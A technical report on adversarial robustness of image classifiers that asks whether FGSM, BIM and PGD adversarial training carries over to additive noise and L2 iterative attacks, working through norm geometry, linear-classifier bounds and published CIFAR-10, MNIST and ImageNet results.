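# Does adversarial training with FGSM, BIM and PGD protect against additive noise and L2 iterative attacks?

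## The attacks, the training method and how transfer is measured

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a machine learning model get it wrong. In image classification, the alteration is often too faint for a person to notice. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed the pixels of a panda photograph by about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record, and the image classifier GoogLeNet then labelled it a gibbon.

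Adversarial training is a common defence in which the developer attacks the model while it is still learning and trains it on the altered images, with their correct labels. The model usually gains some resistance to the attack it trained on, but it may not resist others. This report asks whether training with FGSM, BIM and PGD also protects against random noise added to the image and against iterative attacks that limit the Euclidean (L2) length of the change. No single study seems to have trained on all three attacks and tested on both noise and L2 attacks. The evidence comes from studies that each cover a part and do not always use the same names or settings.

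### Perturbations and budgets

A computer stores an image as a list of numbers x, one for each pixel, or three for each pixel in colour. An attack adds a second list δ, the perturbation. Two measures of its size matter here:

- the L∞ norm, the largest change to any one value: ‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|
- the L2 norm, the Euclidean length over all values: ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … )

The budget ε is the largest perturbation size an attack may use, measured in a stated norm, and the threat model is the set of allowed perturbations. Adding 0.1 to each of three pixels gives an L∞ size of 0.1 but an L2 size of about 0.17, so a budget can't be interpreted without its norm. The next section converts between the two norms for real images.

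Attack budgets are also easy to misread because they can be given on different pixel scales. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) used an L∞ budget of 0.3 on MNIST, which contains small images of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. On CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs in ten classes, it used 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, or about 0.03 on the 0-to-1 scale. Budgets also have a ceiling. According to the same paper, an attacker who can change every pixel by more than 0.5 on the 0-to-1 scale can turn any image into a uniform grey square, which no classifier could reliably label.

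### The gradient attacks

Training a classifier means lowering a loss L(θ, x, y), a number that grows as the model with weights θ does worse on image x with true label y. An attacker who knows the weights can compute the gradient g of the loss with respect to the pixels, which gives the direction and rate at which each pixel would raise the loss. For small changes the loss is roughly linear:

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + δ · g

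The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues maximises the right-hand side under an L∞ budget. Each pixel has its own allowance there, so the best move is to spend all of it everywhere, in whichever direction hurts:

x′ = x + ε · sign(g)

Under an L2 budget the pixels share one allowance, and the best split follows the gradient itself. Dong, Fu and colleagues, in the appendix to *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification*, give this version as

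x′ = x + ε · g / ‖g‖₂

Suppose an image has three pixels and the gradient is (0.6, −0.3, 0.1). The FGSM step is ε(1, −1, 1), so the third pixel moves as far as the first although its gradient component is only a sixth as large. The gradient's length is √0.46, or about 0.68, so the L2 step is about ε(0.88, −0.44, 0.15). This step keeps the relative sizes of the gradient's components, which FGSM discards. The one-step L2 attack has several names, including "Fast Gradient L2" in the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) and "Fast Gradient Method" in Foolbox, a widely used Python library of attacks.

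A real network is only roughly linear, and one long step can overshoot. The basic iterative method (BIM), which Foolbox credits to *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016), takes many short FGSM steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each:

x₀ = x,  xₜ₊₁ = Clip(xₜ + α · sign(gₜ))

Clip pulls any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value back to the limit. For the same three pixels with α = ε/2, the perturbation after one step is (ε/2)(1, −1, 1). If the gradient at the new point is (0.5, −0.2, −0.1), the second step reverses the third pixel and the perturbation becomes (ε, −ε, 0). FGSM would have left that pixel at +ε, where it no longer helps the attacker. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) moved each pixel by 1 unit out of 255 per step, for ten steps, with ε = 8.

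Projected gradient descent (PGD) uses the same update as BIM but starts from a random point within the perturbation budget instead of from the clean image. Different starts lead to different perturbations, and an attacker can restart repeatedly.

L2 BIM replaces the sign with the gradient scaled to unit length, and the per-pixel clip with a projection onto the L2 ball:

xₜ₊₁ = Project(xₜ + α · gₜ / ‖gₜ‖₂)

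If the L2 norm of the accumulated perturbation exceeds ε, the projection scales down the whole perturbation proportionally, whereas the L∞ clip changes only the pixels perturbed by more than ε.

The names are a nuisance. Mądry and colleagues write the multi-step attack as FGSMᵏ and call it "essentially" PGD, and then add the random start in their experiments. An older version of Foolbox's *Gradient-based attacks* page describes BIM as "also known as" PGD without random start. In that version the class called PGD did not start at random either: it was BIM with 40 smaller steps in place of 10, and anyone who wanted Mądry's attack had to ask for a separate class, RandomPGD. The current library switches the random start on for PGD and off for BIM. A paper that reports "PGD (Foolbox)" without a version number may therefore have run either attack. The current defaults are these:

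| Attack | Starts from | Step size | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIM, L∞ | clean image | 0.2 ε | 10 |
| PGD, L∞ | random point | ε/30 | 40 |
| BIM, L2 | clean image | 0.2 ε | 10 |
| PGD, L2 | random point | 0.025 ε | 50 |

At default settings, BIM and PGD differ in step count and step size as well as in the random start, so the random start may have little to do with any difference in their results.

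### Random noise

Additive noise does not depend on the gradient. The attacker draws each δᵢ independently, either from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ (Gaussian noise) or uniformly from the interval between −ε and +ε (uniform noise). The L∞ norm of uniform noise is therefore at most ε, while Gaussian noise has no such limit because a rare value can be very large. The L2 norm of Gaussian noise also varies a little from one noise vector to the next.

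Experimenters usually fix the L2 length of noise when comparing it with an L2 attack. Rauber and Bethge (2020), in *Fast Differentiable Clipping-Aware Normalization and Rescaling*, describe this procedure as a naive adversarial attack that draws noise δ, multiplies it by η = ε/‖δ‖₂ to give it length ε, and adds it to the image. Clipping any pixels that leave their legal range then makes the noise shorter than ε. For example, adding noise (0.3, 0.4, 0), which has length 0.5, to pixels (0.9, 0.5, 0.5) would raise the first pixel above its maximum of 1. Clipping reduces the effective noise to (0.1, 0.4, 0), which has length 0.41. Multiplying the original noise by about 1.22 before clipping restores the length to 0.5. Rauber and Bethge give a formula for the exact factor, which earlier code searched for by trial.

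Clipping shrinks the noise substantially on MNIST, where nearly every pixel is close to black or white. About half of the noise components would push a pixel outside the legal range, so clipping removes them and cuts the noise's L2 length to roughly 70% of its nominal value. If a test doesn't correct for this, an MNIST model that withstands "noise of size ε" has only faced noise of about 0.7ε.

The result also depends on how many noise draws the tester allows. A single draw measures performance under typical noise. Foolbox also has a version that draws repeatedly, 100 times by default, looking for one draw that fools the model. If each draw has a 1% chance of fooling the model on some image, the chance that at least one of 100 independent draws succeeds is about 63%. The same model can therefore look almost immune when tested with one draw and weak when tested with 100. A third design, described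 on the older Foolbox's *Decision-based attacks* page, raises the noise's standard deviation step by step until the model errs, and records that level.

### Adversarial training

Mądry and colleagues state the aim of adversarial training as a minimum over a maximum:

min over θ of  E [ max over δ in S of  L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

S is the set of allowed perturbations, and E is the average over images and labels. The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on the attacked images. In each round, the developer takes a batch of images, attacks the current model on them, and adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the attacked images. This changes the model, so the next round needs new attacks. Danskin's theorem justifies updating the weights with the gradient at the worst-case point, provided the loss is smooth and the attack finds that point. Neither condition holds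 exactly for neural networks, but Mądry and colleagues observed that the adversarial loss still fell steadily.

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so FGSM, BIM and PGD approximate it. Each finds a perturbation whose loss is at most that maximum.

FGSM treats the loss as linear across the whole budget, so training with it requires one extra gradient computation per update. This works tolerably well for small budgets, where Mądry and colleagues found that FGSM produces points close to those PGD finds. For larger budgets, the network can learn to recognise FGSM's narrow and predictable output without becoming robust to much else. The section on tests within the L∞ family discusses this failure.

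BIM computes a new gradient at each step, which lets it follow the curvature of the loss. With seven steps, the number Mądry and colleagues used in training on CIFAR-10, each training update takes eight gradient computations (seven for the attack and one for the weights), compared with two for FGSM. Because BIM always starts from the clean image, it produces the same perturbation for a given image and set of weights.

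PGD picks a new random start each time an image is used, which exposes the model to many different points within the budget over the course of training. Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack 100,000 times on each of five test images per dataset. The end points lay far apart, but their losses were close together, without extreme outliers. The researchers took this as a sign that PGD solves the inner problem about as well as any gradient-based method. This is a conjecture based on experiments, and rare, much worse points may exist that gradients do not lead to.

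FGSM, BIM and PGD training all use the same S, the L∞ box of half-width ε around the image. If two models were trained identically except that one used FGSM and the other PGD, any difference between them under an L2 attack comes from how well each training attack searched the box. Often the training differed in other ways too. Goodfellow and colleagues gave the clean and attacked versions of each image equal weight. Kurakin and colleagues attacked 16 images in every batch of 32, gave those 16 a weight of 0.3, and drew a new ε for each image, because networks trained at one fixed ε had become robust only at that ε. Mądry and colleagues trained on attacked images alone. "FGSM training" can refer to any of these recipes.

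### What "transfer" means

Robustness transfer is a gain in robustness to one attack from training on a different one. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) uses the term this way and includes experiments in which training against one type of perturbation made a model less robust to another.

Most papers on adversarial examples use "transfer" in a different sense from this report. Kurakin and colleagues use it for examples built to fool one model that also fool a second, which lets someone attack a model without seeing its weights. Transfer learning is also unrelated, and means using a network trained for one task as the starting point for another.

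Confusing the first two senses of transfer can make a defence look more robust than it is. If a tester builds L2 examples on an undefended network and shows them to an adversarially trained one, high accuracy may only mean that the examples did not transfer between the networks. The PGD-trained CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues classified 86.0% of images correctly when seven-step PGD was run on a naturally trained copy of the network, and 50.0% when the same attack was run on the model itself. Dong and colleagues criticise DeepSec, an earlier benchmark, for testing its defences with examples generated against undefended models. For gradient attacks such as L2 BIM, evidence of robustness transfer should come from attacks on the defended model itself. Additive noise avoids this problem because it is generated without using a model.

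### Measuring transfer

Studies report robustness in two main ways. Robust accuracy fixes a budget and gives the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly under attack. The other approach asks, for each image, how small a successful perturbation can be. Rauber, Brendel and Bethge (2017), in *Foolbox*, define the quantity as

ρ(x) = the smallest size of δ for which the model misclassifies x + δ

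and average it over images. Others take the median, which stays usable when the attack fails outright on some images and leaves no finite value to average.

Robust accuracy and the median ρ(x) can both be read from the same curve. Robust accuracy at budget ε is the share of images with ρ(x) above ε, counting ρ(x) as zero for images the model already gets wrong. The median is the budget at which robust accuracy falls to 50%. Dong and colleagues plot the whole curve by searching for the smallest successful ε on each image. Testing at a single budget can mislead. The robust accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' MNIST model holds up to 0.3, the budget it trained on, and drops sharply just beyond, so a test at 0.3 and one at a slightly larger budget would support opposite conclusions. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* recommends testing over a wide range of sizes for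 this reason.

Older versions of Foolbox report the mean squared distance by default, which is the squared L2 length divided by the number of pixel values. This ranks perturbations in the same order as the L2 norm, but the figures are not comparable with L2 budgets. Sample sizes are also sometimes small. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019), which compares L∞, L2 and L1 attacks on the same models, computed its L2 figures on 500 images. With that many images, a robust accuracy near 50% has a margin of error of roughly four percentage points either way.

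Both measures also depend on the strength of the attack. A weak attack misses small perturbations that would fool the model, so the model looks more robust than it is. For Mądry and colleagues' MNIST model, robust accuracy fell from 93.2% under 40 steps of PGD to 89.3% under 100 steps with 20 restarts. Rauber and colleagues advise running as many attacks as possible and keeping the smallest perturbation that any of them finds.

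A claim of transfer needs two baselines. An undefended model shows how much damage the test attack does, and a model trained on that attack shows how much robustness could be gained. Goodfellow and colleagues report both for the reverse question, whether training on noise protects against FGSM. On MNIST at a budget of 0.25, FGSM produced an error rate of 89.4% on an undefended network and 17.9% on one trained with FGSM. Networks trained on random noise of the same L∞ size had error rates of 86.2% when every pixel moved by exactly plus or minus ε, and 90.4% with uniform noise. Training on the plus-or-minus-ε noise achieved less than a twentieth of the reduction from FGSM training, and training on uniform noise did slightly worse than no defence. Since FGSM training greatly reduced the error, the poor results from noise training can't be explained by the attack being too strong for any defence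 to help.

These figures should be reported with accuracy on clean images. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues reached 95.2% with ordinary training and 87.3% after PGD training. Under very faint noise, the undefended model would probably still be more accurate, but only because it started 7.9 points higher.

Gradient masking can make a model seem more robust than it is, because the model's gradients mislead the attacker even though misclassified images lie close by. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports it for FGSM training. The trained models resisted attacks on their own gradients better than they resisted examples transferred from other models, although an attacker who sees the weights should have the advantage. Decision-based attacks avoid this problem because they use only the model's predicted label. The best known is the Boundary Attack, from *Decision-Based Adversarial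 Attacks* (2017), which according to Rauber and colleagues finds L2 perturbations as small as those of the best gradient attacks. *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (Schott, Rauber and colleagues, 2018) used both decision-based and gradient-based attacks in several norms.

Masked gradients can explain a gain against L2 BIM but not a gain against additive noise, which is a decision-based attack and is listed as one in Foolbox's older documentation. A study that reports a gain against L2 BIM without also running a decision-based attack, or another attack that does not rely on the model's own gradients, has not ruled out masked gradients.

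## What geometry predicts for noise and L2 attacks

If a model is truly robust within an L∞ budget, geometry guarantees it a small amount of protection against noise and L2 attacks. Any further protection depends on how the classifier's sensitivity is spread across the pixels, which is easy to calculate for a linear classifier but only roughly predictable for a deep network.

### What the L∞ box contains

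A model is truly robust on an image within L∞ budget ε if it correctly labels every point in the box of half-width ε around that image. Uniform noise between −ε and +ε stays inside this box, and so does any perturbation of L2 length ε or less, because no single pixel value can change by more than the length of the whole perturbation. A truly robust model therefore withstands both, whichever attack it was trained on. Over a test set, true L∞ robust accuracy at ε is a lower bound on accuracy under uniform noise of size ε and on robust accuracy against L2 BIM with budget ε.

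The box reliably contains Gaussian noise only when σ is small compared with ε. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values. If σ is a fifth of ε, all the noisy values stay inside the box in about 99.8% of draws. At a quarter of ε this falls to roughly 82%, and at a third of ε nearly every draw has at least one value outside. The model may still classify those draws correctly, but robustness inside the box doesn't guarantee it.

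The guarantee applies only to true robustness, which no attack can establish because an attack checks only the points it reaches. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, treat performance under a given attack as a stand-in for true robustness and call the gap between the two "obscurity". They retested published defences with stronger attacks, including one that estimates gradients from the model's outputs instead of computing them directly. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, accuracy for PixelDefend, a defence that cleans up images before classifying them, fell from 75% to below 10%. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training held up much better, with the retest showing only that its true robust accuracy was below the 47% first measured. PixelDefend's result is more typical, since other researchers quickly show most proposed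 defences to be incorrect, according to Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*.

An FGSM-trained model that resists only FGSM has no guaranteed protection against noise or L2 attacks, however high its accuracy under FGSM. Uniform noise of size ε and L2 perturbations of length ε both lie inside the L∞ ball of radius ε, so they can be used to check a reported L∞ robust accuracy. If the model's accuracy under either one is lower than the reported figure on the same images, the L∞ attack missed errors and the figure is too high.

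### Converting budgets between norms

The largest L2 ball that fits inside the box has radius ε, whatever the dimension, so the box covers all L2 perturbations only up to that length. The corners of the box, where every pixel value has moved by the full ε, have L2 length ε√d, where d is the number of pixel values. Noise drawn uniformly from the box has a mean square of ε²/3 per value, so its typical length is ε√(d/3).

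| | CIFAR-10 | MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel values d | 3,072 | 784 |
| L∞ budget ε | 8/255 (0.031) | 0.3 |
| Guaranteed L2 radius | 0.031 | 0.3 |
| Typical L2 length of uniform noise of size ε | 1.00 | 4.85 |
| L2 length of a box corner | 1.74 | 8.4 |

The MNIST noise figure is before clipping, which would cut it to about 3.4.

On CIFAR-10, uniform noise of length 1.00 stays inside the box, but an L2 attack of length 0.04 can leave it. This is because the box extends much further from its centre towards its corners than along its axes. Uniform noise is spread over all the pixels, so it points roughly towards a corner, while an L2 attack can move along an axis by changing a single pixel.

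Researchers usually set the L2 budget on CIFAR-10 at 0.5, about 16 times the guaranteed radius. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Provable robustness against all adversarial lₚ-perturbations for p ≥ 1*, show that neither the L∞ nor the L2 set of perturbations contains the other when the L2 budget is between ε and ε√d. These bounds are 0.031 and 1.74 here, so a model could in principle be perfectly robust in the L∞ box and fail completely at L2 length 0.5, or the reverse.

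Whether an L2 attack leaves the box depends on how concentrated its perturbation is. A perturbation of length 0.5 spread evenly over all 3,072 values changes each by only 2.3 on the 0-to-255 scale, well inside a budget of 8. If it is spread evenly over fewer than 254 values, about 8% of the image, it changes each by more than 8. L2 BIM follows the gradient, so if a model's gradient is spread over the whole image, most of the L2 perturbations will resemble those it was trained on.

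### Linear classifiers

A linear classifier computes a score f(x) = w · x + b and takes its label from the sign. Suppose that the score is positive and the label correct. For a linear score, the FGSM step is the worst L∞ perturbation, and it lowers the score by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. The worst L2 perturbation is the one-step L2 attack, which lowers the score by its length times ‖w‖₂. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓₚ and Gaussian noise*, derive the distances from the image to the decision boundary, the surface where the label changes:

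L∞ distance = |f(x)| / ‖w‖₁

L2 distance = |f(x)| / ‖w‖₂

If the classifier only just survives L∞ budget ε on this image, then f(x) = ε‖w‖₁, and its L2 distance D is

D = ε · ‖w‖₁ / ‖w‖₂

The ratio of the weights' L1 norm to their L2 norm is 1 when only one weight is non-zero and √d when all d weights have the same size. For the three weights (0.6, −0.3, 0.1), the ratio is 1 / 0.68, or about 1.47. The maximum for three weights is √3, or about 1.73.

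Noise works through the same quantity. Gaussian noise changes the score by w · δ, which is normally distributed with standard deviation σ‖w‖₂. The label flips when this change takes away more than f(x), so

error rate = Φ(−D/σ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z.

The table below applies the two formulas to an image with CIFAR-10's dimensions, at ε = 8/255 and σ = 0.1. These are calculations, not experimental results. In each row, the classifier gives equal weight to some pixel values, ignores the rest, and only just withstands L∞ perturbations of size ε.

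| Pixel values in use | L2 distance D | Error in Gaussian noise, σ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.031 | 38% |
| 31 (1%) | 0.17 | 4% |
| 307 (10%) | 0.55 | about 2 in 100 million |
| 3,072 (all) | 1.74 | practically zero |

All four classifiers have the same L∞ robustness, but their L2 distances differ by up to a factor of 55. One fails on more than a third of noise draws, while another almost never fails. Spreading a classifier's weight evenly over a tenth of the image is enough to raise its L2 distance above the usual budget of 0.5 and make it nearly immune to this noise.

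An L∞ attack of size ε lowers the classifier's margin by ε‖w‖₁, so training against it favours a small ‖w‖₁, which for a given L2 length means weights concentrated on a few pixels. But the classifier has to spread its weights over many pixels if no small set is enough to tell the classes apart, as one would expect for photographs. A large D doesn't by itself show that robustness transfers, because ordinary training on the same data might have produced a larger one.

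For uniform noise, Franceschi and colleagues prove that the noise size a linear classifier tolerates exceeds its L∞ distance by a factor of order ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂. The same ratio sets the L2 distance, so linear classifiers with equal L∞ robustness should rank similarly under noise and under L2 attacks. If the weights point in a random direction, the ratio is close to 0.8√d for large d, which gives a CIFAR-10 classifier an L2 distance of about 1.39. Doubling the uniform noise to 2ε shows the effect of concentration again. The one-pixel classifier now errs on a quarter of the draws, while the classifier with equal weights still makes practically no errors.

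Franceschi and colleagues tested the noise predictions on a linear MNIST classifier that separates the digits 0–4 from 5–9 and on VGG-19, a deep network that classifies ImageNet photographs. They counted noise as successful when at least 1.5% of draws changed the label. Their estimate of the tolerated noise assumes randomly oriented weights and has one constant, which they fitted on the MNIST classifier. With the same constant, the estimate also predicted the noise VGG-19 tolerated well. They also tested quantisation, which rounds pixel values to fewer levels and acts much like uniform noise. Most ImageNet images kept their label when stored with 3 bits per value.

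An L1 attack would expose the bad extreme in the table. It limits the sum of all pixel changes, so it does best by changing only the most heavily weighted pixel. A linear classifier that survives L1 budget ε₁ and L∞ budget ε has a score of at least ε₁ times its largest weight and at least ε‖w‖₁. Since ‖w‖₂² is at most the largest weight times ‖w‖₁, the input's L2 distance to the decision boundary is at least √(ε₁ε). With the common CIFAR-10 budgets of 12 and 8/255, this minimum is 0.61, which is above the usual L2 budget of 0.5. Croce and Hein (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single lₚ-Threat Models*, use a slightly sharper version of this bound. For a classifier that may not be linear, surviving the same two attacks guarantees an L2 distance of only about 0.22.

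The L∞-trained CIFAR-10 network had little L1 robustness, with 7.7% robust accuracy at L1 budget 12. Its robust accuracy was 59.8% at L2 budget 0.5, compared with 48.1% in the L∞ box and 83.7% on clean images. Neither bound explains most of that L2 figure. The network's weights seem far from concentrated on one pixel, but also far from equal.

### From noise errors to L2 distance

The linear noise formula also works backwards. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, start from a measured error rate μ in Gaussian noise and solve for the distance to the nearest error:

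D = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

Φ⁻¹(μ) is the point below which a fraction μ of the standard normal distribution lies, and it is negative when the error rate μ is under one half. The formula assumes that the errors around an image fill a half-space, the region on the far side of a flat boundary. It can be used without knowing the model's weights or how the model was trained.

An error rate of 1% at σ = 0.1 gives a distance to the boundary of 0.23. On CIFAR-10, a typical noise vector at that σ has length 5.54, so a model can classify 99% of perturbations of that length correctly and still have an error more than 20 times closer. In three dimensions, typical noise would have length 0.17, and the gap would not exist. The gap arises because a random direction in 3,072 dimensions is nearly at right angles to any fixed direction, so even a long noise vector moves the input only slightly towards the boundary.

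In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) estimate that a step in a random direction moves an input toward the decision boundary by about 1/√d of the step's length, where d is the input dimension. Noise in a single random direction must therefore be about √d times as long as the smallest L2 perturbation that changes the label. They also study a mixture of noise and attack, in which an attacker draws m random directions and searches for the worst combination of them. This lowers the factor to √(d/m). If m is 1% of d, the factor is 10, so a perturbation that is almost entirely random can still be short.

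These factors describe the noise length at which errors become common, and they are smaller when the tolerated error rate is lower. For a linear example with 2,500 dimensions, *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) reports that the random noise tolerated at a 1% error rate is at least 15 times as long as the adversarial distance. Dividing 50, the square root of 2,500, by the 2.33 standard deviations that correspond to 1% gives about 21, which is consistent with that bound.

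Noise tests therefore measure L2 robustness only coarsely. Under the half-space formula, a model with an L2 distance of 0.5 makes about 3 errors in 10 million draws at σ = 0.1, so a tester who uses 1,000 draws per image can't distinguish it from a model with a distance of 1.5. Even a distance of 0.31 produces only about one error per 1,000 draws. To separate good models from very good ones, the tester has to raise σ until errors appear. The tester can then compare distances, because a model that tolerates twice the σ at the same error rate should have twice the L2 distance.

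High accuracy under noise is also weaker evidence of L2 security than it seems. Ford and colleagues calculate that on ImageNet, the error rate in noise of σ = 0.6 would have to be below 10⁻¹⁵ for the nearest error to be more than an L2 distance of 5 away. An L2 change of 5 is barely visible in an ImageNet image.

### The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality

A real network's errors don't form an exact half-space. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality replaces that assumption with a theorem that holds for error sets of any shape. Add Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to an image, and let μ, below one half, be the share of noisy copies that the model gets wrong. Measure the L2 distance from each noisy copy to its nearest error, counting it as zero for copies already wrong. Then

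median distance ≤ −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

The two sides are equal when the errors fill a half-space, so for a given error rate in noise, this shape puts the typical noisy image as far from the errors as possible.

The inequality also implies that one kind of L2 robustness requires noise robustness. For at least half of the noisy copies at σ = 0.1 to lie 0.5 or more from any error, the error rate under that noise must be below about 3 in 10 million, regardless of how the model was trained.

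The right-hand side is the same expression as in the half-space formula, but the distance on the left is measured from the noisy copies, not the clean image. An L2 attack starts at the clean image, and the theorem gives no bound on the distance from there to an error. For example, a CIFAR-10 model could be correct everywhere within 5.71 of a clean image and wrong everywhere beyond. At σ = 0.1, about 1% of noise vectors are longer than 5.71, so the model's error rate under noise is about 1%. A typical noisy copy lies about 0.16 from an error, within the theorem's limit of 0.23. The clean image is 5.71 from the nearest error, around 25 times the half-space prediction.

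Errors can also lie closer to the clean image than the noise error rate suggests. A thin spike of errors could reach almost to the clean image but occupy so little volume that random noise almost never hits it, while L2 BIM might find it immediately. The noise error rate alone therefore gives no minimum distance from the clean image to the nearest error. It does give a maximum, which is 5.71 for a 1% error rate at σ = 0.1, but this is more than ten times the usual L2 budget. Any tighter link between error rate and distance depends on the shape of the decision boundary, which researchers can only check by experiment.

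A version of the theorem does apply to clean images, but it requires an assumption about how images are generated. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) assumes that a smooth function turns random Gaussian vectors into images. If that function stretches distances by at most a factor of L, and no class contains more than half of the images, then at least 80% of images lie within 2L of an image with a different label. This limits the robustness of every classifier, including adversarially trained ones, and the limit is lower for smoother generators. The assumption may well be false for photographs. The paper notes that if people really are robust to small perturbations, then no smooth, high-dimensional generator of this kind can describe natural images.

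### Where deep networks depart from the linear picture

Many deep networks are piecewise linear. A ReLU network, whose units pass on positive values and turn negative ones into zero, divides the space of images into regions and applies one fixed linear function in each. Croce and Hein's 2019 paper shows that the linear distance formula is exact if the nearest decision boundary, computed with the local weights, is closer than the edge of the region. If the edge is closer, the formula guarantees correct labels only as far as the edge. Beyond the edge, the weights change, and so does the ratio ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂ that links L∞ robustness to robustness against L2 attacks and noise.

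The linear estimates still hold if those changes bend the boundary only a little. Fawzi and colleagues measure the bending by the largest ball that fits against the boundary without crossing it, and prove that their √(d/m) rule holds, up to constants, when that ball is large enough. The ball must be larger for more random perturbations, and largest for pure noise. They then tested the rule on four networks: LeNet on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, and two VGG networks on ImageNet. With m between d and d/100, the average distance was never more than 10% above the prediction. In the cross-sections they plotted, the boundaries were nearly flat except where the regions of three classes met.

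Those are standard networks, and L∞ training could change the shape of the boundary. Ford and colleagues compared L2 distances with noise errors on several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models, and for most images the distance was close to the half-space prediction. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model deviated the most, with errors farther away than its noise results implied. However, the PGD search used to measure these distances may have missed closer errors. If the deviation is real, noise tests underestimate how much L∞ training helps against L2 attacks.

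Some of their two-dimensional slices through image space also look nothing like a half-space. In one, PGD and random noise led to errors in different classes. In another, drawn through two noise errors, the boundary was not near the clean image, although a PGD error lay close to the image in a different direction.

In learning theory, stability under noise is likewise treated as weaker than adversarial robustness. The algorithm in *Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals* (2025) first finds a classifier whose label rarely changes under random perturbations. It also limits how often a point lies in a neighbourhood where nearly every small random step changes the label. The resulting classifier is only "almost-robust", and a separate step must repair it before the adversarial guarantee holds.

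Because nearly all MNIST pixels are black or white, a network can round each one at a threshold of 0.5 before doing anything else. This removes L∞ changes of up to 0.3, including uniform noise of that size, since a black pixel rises to 0.3 at most and a white one falls to 0.7 at least. But Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3 has about a 4.8% chance of pushing each pixel across the threshold, so it flips around 37 of the 784 pixels in each draw.

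An L2 attack can target particular pixels, and flipping ten of them requires a perturbation of L2 length only about 1.6, compared with 8.4 for a corner of the box that the network withstands. L2 BIM may not find those flips, because a hard threshold's output stays constant until a pixel crosses it, so the gradient is zero. A decision-based attack doesn't have that problem. Ford and colleagues report that Mądry and colleagues' MNIST model seems to threshold its input, and that it handles Gaussian noise worse than an ordinarily trained model.

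## Tests within the L∞ family: FGSM, BIM and PGD against one another

The guarantees in the previous section apply only to a model that is robust to every perturbation in the L∞ box. FGSM, BIM and PGD training are all meant to produce such a model, so the first check is whether a network trained on one of these attacks withstands the other two. Networks trained with plain FGSM often fail this check completely, and then they have no L∞ robustness to carry over to additive noise or L2 attacks.

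### FGSM training and PGD training on CIFAR-10

Mądry and colleagues used two residual networks, which are deep networks with shortcuts between layers. One was small, and the other had layers ten times as wide. They trained each network in three ways and attacked every trained version at ε = 8 on the 0-to-255 scale.

| Training | Network | Clean images | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | small | 92.7% | 27.5% | 0.8% |
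| Ordinary | wide | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| FGSM | small | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% |
| FGSM | wide | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| PGD | small | 79.4% | 51.7% | 43.7% |
| PGD | wide | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

The FGSM-trained networks have by far the best accuracy under FGSM, but under PGD they classify fewer than one image in a thousand correctly, slightly worse than networks with no defence. Testing with FGSM alone would therefore put the wide FGSM-trained network 39 points above the wide PGD-trained one. PGD training also helps against FGSM, raising the wide network's accuracy from 32.7% to 56.1%. Under a 20-step PGD attack, the PGD-trained network's accuracy is about 10 points lower than under FGSM.

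FGSM training does better at small budgets, but it can fail abruptly as the budget grows. In *Make Some Noise*, de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022) trained ImageNet classifiers with plain FGSM and tested them against PGD with 50 steps and 10 random restarts. Robust accuracy was 38.2% at ε = 2/255 and 25.9% at 4/255, but 0.08% at 6/255. The collapse did not show in clean accuracy, which was 48.5% at 4/255 and practically the same at 6/255.

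### Label leaking

In the CIFAR-10 table, FGSM raises the wide FGSM-trained network's accuracy from 90.3% on clean images to 95.1% on attacked ones, whereas an effective attack should lower it.

Kurakin and colleagues saw the same effect on ImageNet and named it label leaking. Their FGSM-trained Inception v3 network scored 76.6% on clean images and 88.7% under FGSM at ε = 8. FGSM computes its gradient from the true label and produces a simple, regular perturbation, so the network can learn to infer the label from the perturbation. They count a label as leaked when the network correctly classifies an example built with the true label but misclassifies the version built without it.

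A variant of the attack supports this explanation. It takes one signed step towards the class the network rates least likely, so it doesn't need the true label. A network trained and tested with this variant scored 77.3% on clean images and 73.4% at ε = 8, so the attack lowered accuracy again. The effect also disappeared with iterative attacks, presumably because their output is more varied. The researchers then rechecked the FGSM-trained MNIST network of Goodfellow and colleagues and found that it had leaked only 79 of 10,000 test labels at ε = 0.3, too few to notice among the attack's successes.

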